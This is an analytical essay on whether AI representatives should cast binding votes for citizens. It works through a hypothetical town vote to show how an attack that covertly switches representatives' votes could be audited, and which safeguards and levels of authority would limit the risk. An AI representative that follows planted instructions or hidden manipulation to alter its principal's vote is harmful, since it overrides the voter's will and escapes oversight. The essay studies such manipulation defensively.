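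Whoever answers these questions needs a readable log. Fulay, Demir and colleagues want shareholders to receive each decision with the reasons for it, and to be able to correct misunderstandings. But a manipulated model can write a plausible reason for a manipulated vote. The software should therefore record some facts itself, such as which sentence of the profile the representative used, how it would have voted before reading outside material, and which document changed its vote. The log must also not give the nurse proof of how the representative voted that could be shown to a vote buyer.

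### Auditing the town vote

The council can also check on citizens' behalf. Suppose an attack has switched the votes of 26 opponents, so the charge passes by 506 votes to 494. That is 2.6% of citizens, and the representatives make no other mistakes. An auditor picks 100 citizens at random, asks how they wanted to vote and compares their answers with the votes cast. The chance of finding at least one misrepresented citizen is

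1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

In a system that otherwise makes no errors, one confirmed case would be enough reason to check everyone.

Now suppose the representatives also get 15% of citizens wrong in the ordinary way. The auditor expects 15 errors in the sample without an attack and about 18 with one. The standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies by chance, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.036

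or 3.6 percentage points. That is more than the 2.6 points the attack adds, so the sample can't reveal it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the auditor would need about 1,500 answers, and the town has only 1,000 citizens.

The total number of errors is also a poor guide to whether the result is right. Ordinary errors of 15% mostly cancel out and give the charge a net gain of only 6 votes. With the attack, the net gain is 32, and the charge passes. Auditors should therefore count the errors in each direction separately and test whether they favor one side.

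A sample of 100 is too small for this test as well. The attack would raise the expected lean from 0.6 to 3.2 votes, while chance alone moves it by about 4. Auditors can get a much clearer answer by running all 1,000 representatives with and without the suspicious material, because most ordinary errors appear in both runs and cancel out.

Suppose 50 representatives change their votes between the runs by chance, 25 in each direction, and the material switches another 26 to yes. The auditor would find 51 changes towards yes and 25 towards no. If both directions were equally likely, a gap that large would occur less than once in 200 audits. This comparison, called McNemar's test, requires no time from citizens. But a convincing honest report could produce the same gap, so someone would still have to judge the material.

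Running the representatives twice also misses anything that affects both runs, such as a slanted model or an altered profile. The paper on the 2020 ballot experiment recommends a method that could help. Election staff would vote from a script on randomly chosen machines during opening hours, imitating real voters' choices and speed so that malicious software couldn't recognise the test. Any departure from the script would be the machine's fault. The town could similarly create test citizens with known opinions, put them through the normal interview and leave their votes out of the count.

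### The argument against binding votes

Given these limits, critics of binding AI votes can argue as follows:

1. A vote should bind only if it traces back to the voter's will.
2. No present defence can rule out that an outside party has changed a representative's vote.
3. Many representatives share a model, so one attack can change many votes.
4. People seldom check, so they won't correct enough of these votes in time.
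5. AI votes should therefore not bind for now.

One objection is that people already let others make binding decisions for them. Members of parliament sometimes vote against their constituents' wishes, and *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) compares an AI representative to a lawyer hired for expertise. If the nurse knowingly tells her representative to use its own judgement, its vote still results from her will, even when she would have voted differently.

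This objection is right that permission can replace agreement. But the nurse never permitted a lobby group's hidden instruction. A client can also sue a dishonest lawyer, and voters can remove a politician. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) treats this kind of accountability as a basic reason to keep people responsible for automated decisions. If an AI representative votes wrongly, it is unclear whether the developer, the operator or the nurse should answer for it.

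The demand to rule out manipulation also seems unfair, because human voting doesn't meet it. Campaigns mislead voters, and lobbyists and donors influence politicians. The useful comparison is between how many votes a campaign would change if people voted themselves and how many the same campaign would change if their representatives voted for them. No study seems to have tested this. Some defences, such as limiting the voting program's input to numbers and fixed labels, work well against one kind of attack but don't stop a dishonest developer or operator.

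People share sources of influence too. A whole town may watch the same television channel, and someone who bribes a few members of parliament can change the law for millions. But viewers of one broadcast bring different experiences to it and argue about it afterwards, while copies of one model with similar prompts may all respond in the same way. Fulay, Demir and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs worsened a market fall by moving together. Using several models would limit how far an attack spreads.

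The danger is greater in liquid democracy, where people can pass their votes to a delegate who can pass them on again. Xia and colleagues warn that a single capable AI agent could collect many people's votes this way. Giving each citizen a separate representative avoids this in principle, but 1,000 representatives built on one model can act almost like a single delegate with 1,000 votes.

Finally, most voters don't check how their member of parliament votes either. They don't have to, because parliamentary votes are usually public and journalists or rival parties check them for everyone. But a citizen's vote is secret, so the nurse may be the only person who can tell that hers is wrong. The town could require everyone to review their votes, and the 2022 ballot experiment suggests that this would work for people who know what they want. Reviewing votes would take up some of the time that representatives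 were supposed to save, though less than researching them would.

The argument is therefore convincing for close, secret votes that are hard to reverse, especially if most representatives share a model. It doesn't show that AI votes should never bind, because its claims about defences, shared models and checking describe current systems and might not hold for better ones.

### The case for AI votes and its conditions

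Schneier and Sanders are hopeful about political proxies, but only if people can trust them. They say the idea won't work if a proxy might misunderstand the person it represents, favour the company that built it or get hacked. If developers solve these problems, citizens could vote on hundreds of detailed measures, and people who rarely vote now could have a more equal say.

Their most basic worry is that citizens who leave political discussion and debate to software may lose the ability to govern themselves, because people form their political opinions partly through these activities. This worry would apply even to a perfectly secure proxy. It is a reason to have AI help people take part, even if it could vote accurately without them.

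Lavi goes further, proposing that every citizen's agent should vote on every bill. Citizens would decide how much freedom their agents have and when to step in. Lavi assumes that engineers will have solved errors, bias and safety problems first, and accepts that moving government online could make it easier to manipulate agents quickly and on a large scale. As a partial remedy, citizens could choose which sources their agents read.

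The proposal is weakest on privacy. Lavi suggests that people may no longer need anonymous votes once political power is widely shared, but a vote buyer or a threatening employer would still want to know how they voted. Lavi also thinks the model has only a slight chance of adoption and defends work on it as a kind of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of a huge benefit justifies the effort. This argument supports research better than it supports binding votes, because it leaves out the harm a badly protected system could do.

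In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose stricter conditions for a related technology, simulations that predict how populations will behave. They argue that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings, or simulate people without their participation. Someone identifiable must answer for every important choice. The body that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected need a formal way to contest the results.

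A personal representative meets the participation condition more easily than a simulation does, because the nurse trains her representative herself. A model that guesses the opinions of citizens who never signed up would fail that condition. The other conditions apply well to the town. For example, the council wants revenue from the charge, so it shouldn't choose the auditor.

### What 746 participants thought

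The study by Anthis and colleagues is useful evidence of how people feel about being represented. Each of the 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and decided alone.

The participants also rated how fair each process was, including whether it was consistent, unbiased and based on accurate information. They rated representation fairer than the single AI and not significantly less fair than direct discussion. But 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the agents to influence the result.

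These answers are compatible, because the fairness questions were about a process nobody had attacked, while the worry was about what others might do in future. The fairness ratings are weak evidence of security, because people who don't notice manipulation may still call the process fair.

The study provides even less evidence about binding votes. The budgets had no real consequences, and under the researchers' instructions, representatives could not accept or reject proposals on a participant's behalf. The direct discussion was also with AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans. One participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues recommend using representatives to amplify human participation, not to replace it.

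### Advisory, ratified and binding use

The town could give its representatives different amounts of authority.

| Use | How the nurse's vote counts | What an attacker has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The representative recommends, and she votes herself | Mislead her through the recommendation | She may follow bad advice |
| Ratified | The representative prepares a vote, which counts once she approves it | Change the vote and get it past her | She may approve without reading, or not answer |
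| Binding with an override | The representative's vote counts unless she votes herself | Change the vote and hope that she doesn't look | Few people look |
| Binding without an override | The representative's vote is final | Change the vote | She can't correct it |

In *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, a direct vote always replaces the delegate's vote on that issue, and the voter doesn't have to cancel the delegation first. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about software that acts on people's online accounts, says permission should be limited in scope and easy to withdraw. The nurse could, for example, let her representative vote on park benches but not on taxes. If she withdrew permission after the count, her representative's vote would still stand.

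Ratification protects the represented person only if she gives a vote some thought before approving it. Rymon warns in a review that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions and gradually lose the skill to oversee them. The platform could ask how she would vote before showing her the vote the AI prepared, as in a good audit.

Advisory use leaves the most control with citizens, but Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation's results can gain authority once they enter the official record, even if everyone knew at first that they were provisional. A council that publishes "506 representatives support the charge" may find it hard to ignore that number later. The council should publish the measured error rate and lean along with the count.

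Estonia has held elections online for more than 15 years, but its electoral committee narrowly voted against introducing mobile phone voting at the 2025 local elections because of concerns about how to audit it, according to Baltic News' *Estonia’s mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025).

Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose testing AI representatives in shareholder votes. Many small investors have almost no say now, and only 2% of those eligible joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard that let them choose a voting policy. Even an imperfect representative might therefore give them more influence. Researchers could also ask investors how they would have voted and measure the AI's errors before anyone tries the same system in politics.

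If a town did want some binding votes, it could start with decisions that are easy to reverse and let the representatives' count stand only when the margin is too large to have come from an undetected attack. If a proposal had 300 supporters and 700 opponents, an attacker would need to switch 201 votes to pass it, and an audit of 100 citizens would find about 20 of the switched votes. The congestion charge, with a margin of 40 votes, would go to an ordinary ballot.
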